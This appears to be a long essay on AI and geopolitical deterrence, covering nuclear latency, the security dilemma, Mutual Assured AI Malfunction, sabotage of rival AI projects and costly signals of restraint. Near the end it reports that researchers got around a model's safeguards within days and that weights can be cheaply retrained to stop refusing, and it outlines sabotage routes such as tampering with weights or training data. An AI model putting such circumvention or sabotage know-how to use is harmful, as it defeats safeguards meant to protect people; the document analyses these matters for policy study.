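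Kavka expected few real examples, because bluffing usually has a fair chance of working. He made an exception for groups that decide collectively, since they have trouble keeping a bluff secret. AI companies seem to have the same problem. Mills, for example, found more than two dozen sources for her account of private debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that wanted to bluff with a company's model would have to hide the bluff from the people who run it.

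A holder that will attack only under certain conditions may be no danger to a neighbour that leaves it alone, but a serious danger to one that is about to cross its border.

### Whether a pointed gun is already in use

Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, argued in his introduction to *Protest and Survive* (1981) that American presidents had repeatedly used nuclear weapons since 1945, in the way that someone uses a gun when he points it at another person's head, whether or not he pulls the trigger. In the transcript *An Ordinary Insanity* (2026), he adds that the best use of a gun is to get one's way without firing it.

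Ellsberg's 1981 list of a dozen episodes includes President Eisenhower's secret nuclear threats against China in 1953, over the settlement in Korea, and the warnings of massive escalation that Henry Kissinger passed to North Vietnam on behalf of President Nixon. In most of these episodes, Ellsberg wrote, the target was a much weaker opponent with no nuclear weapons. Even the Soviet Union was far behind for years. In mid-1961 it had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40.

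The evidence varies in quality. President Truman liked to say that he forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to drop the bomb. Ellsberg calls the story an archetype of later threats but reports that another researcher, Barry Blechman, doubted it. Blechman found that Truman had told it at least seven times, never before 1960, with inconsistencies and no supporting evidence. In another example, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin blockade in 1948. Officials described them as "atomic-capable", but historians later established that the planes sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs.

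Some entries on Ellsberg's list of nuclear threats are plans, such as Eisenhower's secret order in 1958 to prepare to use nuclear weapons if Iraq moved on Kuwait's oilfields. A plan can't coerce a government that hasn't heard of it. Ellsberg replies that the US government often made sure the Soviets knew what it was hiding from Americans. He also sets aside whether the threats worked and stresses that presidents thought they had, and so kept making them.

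A review of Ellsberg's later book in Undark quotes a broader claim, that getting one's way without firing is "a major purpose for owning the gun". That may well be true, but most of the cases on the 1981 list involve a warning, an alert or a deployment, not possession alone. Ellsberg's argument shows that brandishing a weapon is a kind of use, in the terms used here, even if the weapon is never fired. The Supreme Court drew a similar line between brandishing and possession in *Bailey*.

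Officials can come very close to making a threat without stating one. In February 1980 a television interviewer asked William Dyess, a State Department spokesman, whether the United States might strike first. Dyess declined to comment, but said the Soviets knew that an American president had twice dropped this terrible weapon on human beings, and would have to take that into account. He made no specific threat, but it would be odd to treat his remark as only a history lesson. An official who answers a question about a foreign dispute by mentioning how good his country's AI models have become at hacking is doing much the same.

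### Evidence from countries that could build the bomb

Countries that could build nuclear weapons but haven't are the nearest historical parallel to a state that has the compute for a dangerous AI model but hasn't trained one. In 2015, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two ways to make fuel for a bomb, covering every country from 1939 to 2012. About thirty countries had such a plant at some point. In their statistical comparison, countries with this capability were less likely to become targets of military disputes, which range from threats of force to war.

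In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark also compared countries statistically, but looked at economic and diplomatic reactions as well as conflict. They found few reliable deterrent benefits and drew attention to burdens such as sanctions.

Tristan Volpe studied compellence, using histories of negotiations with countries such as North Korea and Iran. A country that bargains with its latent capability threatens to build the bomb unless it gets what it wants, and promises to stop if it does. Both the threat and the promise have to be believable. Nobody believes the threat if the country has too little nuclear technology, or the promise if it has too much, so Volpe concluded that leverage is greatest somewhere in between.

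A crude model illustrates this. Let *x* be how close the country is to a bomb, from 0 to 1, and suppose its threat is believable to degree *x* and its promise to degree 1 − *x*. If leverage is the product, *x*(1 − *x*), it equals 0.09 when *x* is 0.1, rises to 0.25 at 0.5, and falls to 0.09 at 0.9. Real leverage may not peak in the middle, but a country can lose bargaining power by getting closer to the bomb.

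In his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann describes three ways in which a country without a bomb might deter its enemies: it can threaten to build one, it can build one during a long conflict and strike later, or it can leave them unsure whether it already has one. His statistics and case studies suggest that latency strengthens deterrence and increases influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. Restraint helps, since a country that appears to be racing for the bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack.

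Researchers disagree most sharply over whether latency keeps a country out of military disputes. Volpe's finding doesn't depend on the answer, because a country could win concessions from Washington with technology that wouldn't deter a neighbour from invading. Fuhrmann's later work allows that latency can bring both benefits and burdens, so much of the remaining dispute is over when one outweighs the other.

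It is hard to tell whether nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb without having built one, deters attacks, because countries don't acquire nuclear technology at random. Suppose latency cuts the yearly risk of attack by a third, but only countries in dangerous regions want it. Their risk falls from 6% to 4%, but countries elsewhere face only 3%, so latency would seem to attract attacks. Now suppose latency has no effect, but the countries that have it tend to be rich, with powerful allies, and their risk was always 1%. Comparing them with countries at 3% would make latency look protective.

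Researchers adjust for wealth, alliances and past conflicts, but they can't measure everything a government knew when it decided to build a plant. With only about thirty countries to study, a few unusual cases can affect the result. Successful deterrence also leaves little evidence, because an enemy that decides against an attack rarely discloses it.

Volpe's argument suggests that a state offering to stop just short of a dangerous AI capability would struggle to convince others that it would. A country close to a bomb may still need months to build one, and inspectors could catch it breaking its promise in that time. But the owner of a finished model may need only to change the model's instructions.

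### Showing a capability can ruin it

A holder who wants to deter a rival has to reveal something about its capability, which may help the rival prepare. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that secrecy keeps a capability useful in war but gives up its political value in peacetime. They argue that a state has more reason to reveal a capability if its rival couldn't do much about it even when warned, or if the state has other ways of doing the same job. It has more reason to conceal a capability that is unique and easy to counter.

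Hacking tools are often very easy to counter because many rely on a single flaw. To prove that it can shut down a power station, an attacker may have to reveal enough for the operator to find and repair that flaw, whereas a military can parade its tanks and still use them afterwards. Lonergan likewise expects AI capabilities to be especially hard to signal by revealing or brandishing them, because AI is opaque and there are incentives for secrecy.

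A state gives up less by demonstrating an attack if it has a model that can find more flaws. A state with only one working attack loses its whole stock by demonstrating it, while a state with 20 unrelated attacks loses only 5%, and a good model can find more. Anthropic, for example, could describe the OpenBSD flaw and still leave readers convinced that Mythos Preview would find others.

The deterrent effect of an unused capability doesn't last indefinitely. Once a state announces the capability, everyone knows to look for flaws in their systems, and defenders eventually get similar models. If a state revealed its lead early to deter a rival, the rival might have repaired most of what the model could attack by the time a crisis came two years later. Hiding the lead would preserve the advantage of surprise but deter nobody.

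### What a withheld model tells a rival

When a developer announces a powerful model but keeps it from the public, foreign governments learn more about the model's capability than about the developer's intent, as they did from OpenAI's label for Astra. A cautious company would withhold a dangerous model, and so would one reserving it for its government's hackers. If both are equally likely to withhold it, the decision is not evidence of either motive. The company's later actions are more informative. For example, Anthropic's partners repaired widely used software such as FFmpeg, and those repairs also protect Chinese users.

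The announcement of Mythos Preview was incomplete as a deterrent because it revealed a capability to rivals without specifying an act that would bring retaliation. Washington could have made a threat by saying, for instance, that it would answer a blockade with attacks on the blockading country's ports.

A general lead in AI is even harder to turn into a specific threat. Lonergan, following Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity, which powers many other things but is not itself a military capability. Schelling noted that a deterrent's meaning is often clear from the deterrent itself. It was obvious, for example, what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to resist. A rival could not tell from a data centre in Texas what its owner would defend or how, so it would not know what to avoid.

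Bundy's existential deterrence worked despite its vagueness, but the uncertainty was about how a nuclear war would unfold, and that was a known kind of catastrophe. With a general AI lead, a rival may not know whether the holder could do it any serious harm. Some governments will fear such a lead more than a known weapon, while others will dismiss it as marketing. Because their reactions are so hard to predict, the lead is a poor tool for getting them to do anything in particular.

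A lead in AI can be dangerous even if it can't be used to back a threat. Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to determine a ship's position at sea, was made for commercial navigation, but it let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

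Their example for AI is undersea sensing. If AI made research in that field ten times faster from 2030, it would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, perhaps enough to find submarines that navies now expect to stay hidden. A state with such sensors would not have to threaten its rivals for them to lose confidence that their missiles could survive a first strike. The rivals might see this coming years before anyone had built the sensors.

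## Why rivals may attack a capability before it is used

A government that expects its rival to be able to find its submarines by 2040 can try to wreck the rival's research now, while its own missiles still discourage retaliation. That would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a future shift in power. A government attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. A preventive attacker treats the capability itself as the threat, sometimes before the other side has it, and may not think the other side has decided to do anything.

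### How safety measures frighten the neighbours

The political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. No world government protects states from each other, so each state gathers power to feel safe. Its neighbours then feel less safe and gather more power themselves, even if nobody wants a war.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasted states with householders. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but states have fewer purely defensive options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, stop other countries' trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built the fleet that worried Eyre Crowe, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army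 conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about invasion, but he overlooked the German colonies and merchant ships that the Royal Navy could seize in any quarrel, whether or not Britain planned to.

Trust would make such attacks less likely, but Jervis, like Mearsheimer, worried about future leaders. How much this matters depends on how badly a state would suffer if it trusted a rival and was wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. Americans later disagreed about how much they could safely risk with the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive if the Soviet Union built one first,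 while supporters thought catastrophe would then be almost certain.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the means of attack look like the means of defence. A state can show that it is peaceful by buying only the means of defence, but only if its neighbours can tell them from the means of attack. Otherwise, they can't distinguish it from an aggressor, and if attacking is also easier, even a peaceful state has a reason to strike first.

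Mythos Preview came close to this worst case in April 2026, because the same skill could be used for attack and defense, and flaws took longer to repair than to exploit. The attacker's advantage may shrink as old flaws disappear, but the two uses will still look alike.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

States sometimes escape the dilemma by agreeing to limit a weapon and checking that everyone complies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies to find out when this works. It considers how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors have to look closely when military and civilian uses look alike, but if the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

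A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make fuel for bombs, so nuclear inspections have to be intrusive. But nuclear technology has few other uses, and inspectors learn little from it about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but mentioned no wider danger to national security. Shipbuilding, by contrast, matters to every trading nation, but battleships had heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors.

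In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on weapons that attack satellites. Soviet negotiators often asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. The two sides never agreed on a ban.

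Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it. An inspector would need to see a company's model, its instructions and the records of its work to tell whether the company was using it to repair software or to prepare attacks. That access would also reveal commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. The company could also change the instructions an hour after the inspector left.

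They suggest that governments may have more success restricting how others use such technologies than whether they develop or possess them. They acknowledge that a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable if the violation is a hacked hospital network, but not if the government fears it would not survive the first violation.

### The commitment problem

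In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is costly, there should usually be some division of the stakes that both sides prefer to fighting. Fear alone therefore doesn't explain why two states would fight rather than make a deal. They may miss an acceptable deal because each hides its weaknesses or exaggerates its strength. They may also see one but be unable to make it because one of them would have a reason to break it later, which is known as the commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed how a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

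Suppose two states dispute a shipping route that yields benefits worth 1 a year. Each values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so the route is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in all. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the route for good. One state is getting weaker. It has a 0.5 chance of winning a war this year but only a 0.1 chance from next year on. For this state:

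- war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4
- war next year is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

The rising state wants peace, so it offers the weaker state all of this year's benefit. From next year, the weaker state can gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state no longer has to give it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the weaker state, which is less than the 4 it can get by attacking now, so it attacks.

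Both states could have done better than war. If the rising state could guarantee its rival a third of the route's benefits in every later year, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4 to the weaker state, as much as war. The rising state would get 6 instead of the 4 it can expect from fighting. But it can't make that guarantee, because both sides know that next year it would be able to keep everything.

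The result depends on how far and how fast power shifts. If the weaker state's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, war next year would still be worth 3.5 to it. The rising state would have to keep making concessions to avoid that war, so peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 to the weaker state, slightly more than war now. The losses from fighting also matter. If they were 5 for each side, war now would be worth nothing to the weaker state, and it would prefer even the worst peace.

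So far the rising state takes whatever it can get. Now suppose that it might be restrained and leave its rival half the route's benefits later. Peace with a restrained state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to the weaker one, and peace with an exploitative state is still worth 1. If *p* is the chance of exploitation, peace is at least as good as war when

5.5 − 4.5*p* ≥ 4, so *p* ≤ 1/3.

The weaker state should keep the peace if it thinks the chance of exploitation is at most one in three. Mearsheimer's advice to assume the worst means treating exploitation as certain, which makes every large shift in power a reason for war.

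With AI, a rival has more to be unsure about. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that an overwhelming AI lead is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the lead to destroy them. If a government put the first at 50%, and each of the others at 50% given those before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. That is well below a third, but a government that stood to lose its independence, rather than just a shipping route, might tolerate much less risk. A leading state can also try to lower these estimates by showing that it will hold back.

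### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it loses control, it endangers itself too. They conclude that rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished, and that a state that expects this has little reason to start.

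"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers already deter one another from seeking AI dominance, because each could sabotage a rival's project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. It opposes an American congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build advanced AI, arguing that China would act before the project succeeded.

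Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state can suffer sabotage merely for building an AI capability, even if it has promised never to use it against anyone. The punishment also works differently, because a state that is losing the AI race might welcome an exchange of sabotage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND analyst Karl Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen.

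For MAIM to work as described, an AI lead would have to be decisive, or at least appear so. Rivals would also have to anticipate it, be able to sabotage it, and keep the resulting conflict from spreading.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Patell and Guest use a definition that also requires that the holder could keep that position indefinitely, so being the first to build a powerful AI would not be enough if others could catch up a year later.

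Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from lesser forms of dominance that would leave it intact, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. They think a monopoly could come from AI systems that develop better AI without human help. Suppose one system does research at 100 times human speed and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. The owner might then find every hidden submarine, or build a missile defence that works.

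Fearon doubts that AI could bring about such a large shift in power. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the AI's owner would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop all of them from reaching their targets. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If an enemy had 200 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 13%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

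The enemy would also adapt. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its routes by tossing a coin, which no intelligence could predict. It could move its submarines to large lakes, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon also points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with its enemies' but whose nuclear weapons have made it quite safe from invasion. An AI boom that made the United States or China much richer would not change that.

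Zachary Burdette and co-authors at RAND also doubt that any state could gain a decisive advantage through AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that losing the race would be much less frightening without such an advantage, because the other countries together could resist the winner and might catch up.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all future military innovation and might produce weapons nobody can foresee today. Fearon responds that if analysts may assume any ability that the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy AI research everywhere at once, including in their own country. On that assumption, even racing for such powers would not make sense, because nobody could trust their own leaders with them.

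Fearon has the better argument about nuclear deterrence, since the countermeasures he lists are mostly cheap compared with what an attacker would need. His argument is weaker on lesser forms of dominance. A country safe from invasion may still lose its electricity, and a threat of nuclear war over a blackout might not be believable. He also accepts that even a modest improvement in a first strike's chances of success could set off a costly and dangerous arms race.

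### Whether rivals would see it coming

An AI project large enough to matter needs huge data centres and employs many people. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on one would be easy. They write that at most companies, a spy would need only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

A data centre is easier to observe than the abilities of the models inside it, which a better training method could suddenly improve without any new buildings. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection with colleagues, that the most dangerous time may be a long period before anyone has built advanced AI, when governments have to guess at each other's progress. She therefore thinks faster and more open development could be safer. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe assume that commercial pressure will keep most breakthroughs public. That assumption becomes less reliable if companies keep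 their best models for internal use, as people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed.

Intelligence services also have to tell dangerous AI projects from ordinary ones. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a service correctly identifies 90% of these bids but also wrongly flags 10% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If a government attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless.

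Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone. They suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, without showing any code to a foreign official. This is meant to ease the conflict between checking and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe, but Hendrycks and colleagues call it speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system. A government that believes it is a year away from losing its independence may not have time to negotiate such an arrangement.

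### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways to attack an AI project, including insiders tampering with the weights or the training data, hackers making chips fail more often, and attacks on cooling systems and power plants, with missiles as a last resort. They estimate that putting a data centre underground to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

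Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to expect less from such attacks. The American AI industry is large and spread among several companies, so a few small strikes would fall far short of crippling it. Subtle attacks are easier to hide but probably do less damage. If a training run fails, the developer can go back to a saved copy of the model, and its researchers will still know how they built it. Most sabotage would therefore delay a project rather than end it.

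An attack meant to delay a rival's program can backfire. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq responded by expanding its weapons effort and hiding it better, and inspectors discovered how far the effort had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI company that lost a training run to sabotage could likewise split its next one among several secret sites.

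The MAIM argument requires a state planning a bid for dominance to expect that rivals will disable its project each time it gets close. No single attack has to end the project permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that rivals could threaten things other than AI. If they have to do that, however, the deterrence comes from older military threats.

Training results are hard to predict, so a saboteur can make an attack look like an ordinary failure. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes this as an advantage because it avoids a diplomatic crisis. But a developer who blames a faulty chip for the failure won't be deterred from trying again. The paper also says that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and a government could make that known while keeping individual operations secret. Developers would then suspect sabotage whenever a training run went badly, including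 the many times when the cause was a bug.

### Whether escalation would stay limited

Hendrycks and colleagues want the AI powers to agree on an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts by seriousness. Their example starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. If everyone understands the ladder, a government that discovers a cyberattack on a training run is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths if a rival fired missiles at them.

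An escalation ladder would be harder to follow in a crisis than on paper. Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that small attacks can grow into big wars, and that nobody can be sure in advance which attack would bring a nuclear response. A victim may also blame the wrong country. An attack on a data centre's power supply could shut down a nearby hospital, and the victim's government might not believe this was an accident.

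The first and last parts of the MAIM argument are also hard to reconcile. If an AI lead would decide the fate of every other country, a trailing state has a reason to keep escalating until it stops the project, and the leading state has a reason to fight hard to protect it. If the lead matters less than that, restraint is more plausible, but sabotage on that scale is harder to justify.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe extreme escalation as the typical result of a superintelligence Manhattan Project. They argue that the alternatives to deterrence are worse, because a voluntary pause would collapse if nobody could check compliance, and removing all restraints would help terrorists. They also note that nuclear deterrence needed deliberate maintenance, such as the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The need for maintenance is a good reason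 to agree on rules before a crisis, but it is weaker support for the claim that the standoff already exists, since much of what would make it stable has yet to be built.

### How often states have attacked early

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes gives some idea of how governments behave when a rival is about to become much more dangerous. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from the Second World War to 2000 in which states attacked such programmes or seriously considered doing so. States considered attacks more often than they carried them out. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but did not. Most attacks were part of wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iran and Iraq's bombing of each other's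 reactors in the 1980s. The best-known exception is Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three things made a state more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme or consider doing so: a past violent conflict between the two, a highly autocratic government in the other country, and very different foreign policy interests. All three bear on what the attacker expected the other country to do with a bomb, so the finding fits Wendt's view of threats better than a view based on capability alone.

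The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so the findings offer limited reassurance. But nearly every nuclear programme that was bombed belonged to a country without nuclear weapons, and so did Iran's, which Israel and the United States struck in 2025. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate with them.

Burdette and co-authors rate a preventive war over AI as unlikely. Patell and Guest place that estimate at the low end of current opinion and the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Mueller, who has written with Burdette, adds that China may prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would prevent this. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control an advanced AI that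 a private company had built.

The low estimate is convincing for open war, but covert sabotage takes far fewer resources. In the shipping example, suppose that preserving the present balance of power would be worth 5 to the weaker state, compared with 1 if the shift goes ahead. An operation that uses resources worth 0.1 and has only a 10% chance of success is then worth trying, because its expected gain is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. But if each side would lose 20 in a war, as it well might in a nuclear war, fighting now would be worth −15 to the weaker state, which is 16 less than accepting the shift. Even a 2% chance that the sabotage would start such a war adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 16 = 0.32. Together with the 0.1 in resources, that outweighs the expected gain.

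These calculations depend on the attacker's beliefs, which may be wrong. Mueller therefore advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential to a nervous rival. Companies trying to attract investors, however, have an incentive to exaggerate it.

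## Whether a possessor can prove that it will hold back

A leading state could also try to calm its rivals by convincing them that it won't use its AI against them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would decide not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning threaten their survival, even if its AI made this easy. A government could keep that promise and still spy on a rival or cut off its electricity for a week, so restraint addresses only a rival's gravest fear, which is for its survival.

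American companies build the models, but Patell and Guest focus on the American government because it would be the one to launch an attack. It can buy capabilities from the companies, and rivals may overestimate how closely the two work together. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States, though some Americans would see it as a concession to enemies. They say a preventive war with a strong rival would be very damaging even if the United States won. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

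### Why a promise may not last

A promise made today has to bind a state that may later be far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Governments hold back partly because others can hurt them. If AI removed that constraint, a government's earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do next. A penalty of $100 billion might also seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

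Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that growing power makes a state's threats easier to believe and its promises of restraint harder to believe. A rising state will be better able to fight over an island later, so it is more believable when it says it will fight and less believable when it says it will leave the island alone.

The type shift problem is the familiar worry that a state's intentions can change. Theorists use "type" for a state's hidden preferences, and their models usually assume that these stay fixed. But leaders might change their minds because dominance has come within reach. No leader has ever held the kind of power that rivals fear from AI, so there is no record of how leaders behave with it.

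Patell and Guest model both problems as a simple game. A leading state, which may be restrained or aggressive, signals restraint. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war. An aggressive state would gain 100 from exploitation, a restrained state would gain nothing from it, and the rival would lose 200 in either case. If nobody attacks, both sides get 0.

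### Four ways to pay for trust

A signal that costs nothing is easy to fake, so scholars have looked for costly ones. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes sinking costs, where a state bears the cost immediately, from tying hands, where it bears the cost later if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more by classifying signals by when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its later actions.

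| | Cost is the same whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| State pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

Sunk costs cannot prove restraint in this game. A restrained state would give up as much as 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive state would give up as much as 120, because being trusted lets it avoid that loss and gain 100 from exploitation. The rival learns nothing from the sacrifice, because an aggressive state would make any sacrifice that a restrained one would.

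Instalment costs have the same defect. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it, which he estimates at about $260 million a year, is an instalment cost. An aggressive state would accept such payments as the price of waiting until it was strong enough to attack.

Tying hands can work because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its promise. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage and 0 by holding back. A penalty of 110 would turn the gain into a loss of 10, so the state would hold back. With a penalty of 90, it would still gain 10 by exploiting its advantage. The penalty therefore has to be at least as large as the gain from exploitation.

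The rival doesn't learn which type of state it faces, since both types make the promise. It doesn't need to know, as long as it is confident about the size of the penalty. Patell and Guest find an exception if the penalty is large enough and an aggressive state fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears war. Such a state would refuse to make the promise, which would reveal its intentions.

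A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, particularly if the country gained from it. Other governments could normally retaliate in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a tyrant loses the admiration that a generous leader would enjoy, but they doubt it would be large enough.

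Domestic law could also make a first strike harder. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a stronger say over one, but existing proposals are poorly suited to AI. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-directed attack might last only a few hours and involve no soldiers. Presidents can also keep a covert operation from most of Congress, in some circumstances indefinitely.

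Reducible costs are ones that a state pays now but recovers later if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest propose escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it attacked. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state would wait until then to attack. They therefore suggest keeping AI chips permanently in another country while American companies use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone.

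The deposit would still have to be worth more than an aggressor could gain by attacking. The aggressor might also try to seize the chips, although it would have to overcome the host and its main target at the same time. American leaders would dislike the scheme because a rival could put pressure on the host. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much control today.

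In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal became more believable when costs were high, but only reducible costs helped when costs were low. This is mildly encouraging for escrow. The result for sunk costs seems to contradict Patell and Guest, but Quek was mainly interested in signals of a willingness to fight. A state that cares strongly about a dispute has more to gain from being believed than one that is bluffing, so it will accept higher costs. When the signal is a promise of restraint, a state that is lying has more to gain from being believed than one that is sincere.

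Even a good signal can fail if intentions change. In the game, the rival loses 20 if it goes to war. If it keeps the peace, it loses 200*p* on average, where *p* is the chance that the other state becomes aggressive and exploits its advantage. The rival therefore keeps the peace only if *p* is at most 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. If the chance of such a change were 1% each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in the eleventh year.

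This calculation assumes that the penalty no longer restrains the state after its leadership changes. A penalty of 110 would still stop a new leader who valued exploitation at 100, but not one who valued it at 300. A state that wants its promise to outlast its present leaders therefore has to set the penalty high enough to stop the worst successor a rival can plausibly imagine.

### Removing the option

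Instead of finding a large enough penalty for attacking, a state could make its own attack impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state could build AI that lacks the dangerous capability, or AI that has it but refuses to use it even when its operator asks.

Developers can't easily leave out a dangerous capability, because it can arise as a by-product of general skills, as hacking did in Mythos Preview. Moonshot tried to filter hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro but removed only part of the skill. Special hardware might eventually prevent a system from acquiring certain capabilities, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

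Refusals are no more secure. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, without access to its weights. Someone who has the weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing. The American government could do this to any model whose weights it obtained, so a rival would need to know that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers describe how a model should behave. They value this more as a signal than as a guarantee.

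The rival would also have to be sure that there was no hidden model without the guarantee. That could require tracking large amounts of compute throughout the United States to rule out a secret data centre.

Inventions cause a different problem. A model that refused to plan attacks might still help scientists develop a better underwater sensor for studying whales. The navy could then use the sensor to find submarines without the model's help. To prevent this, the guarantee would have to rule out much useful research, and few governments would accept that.

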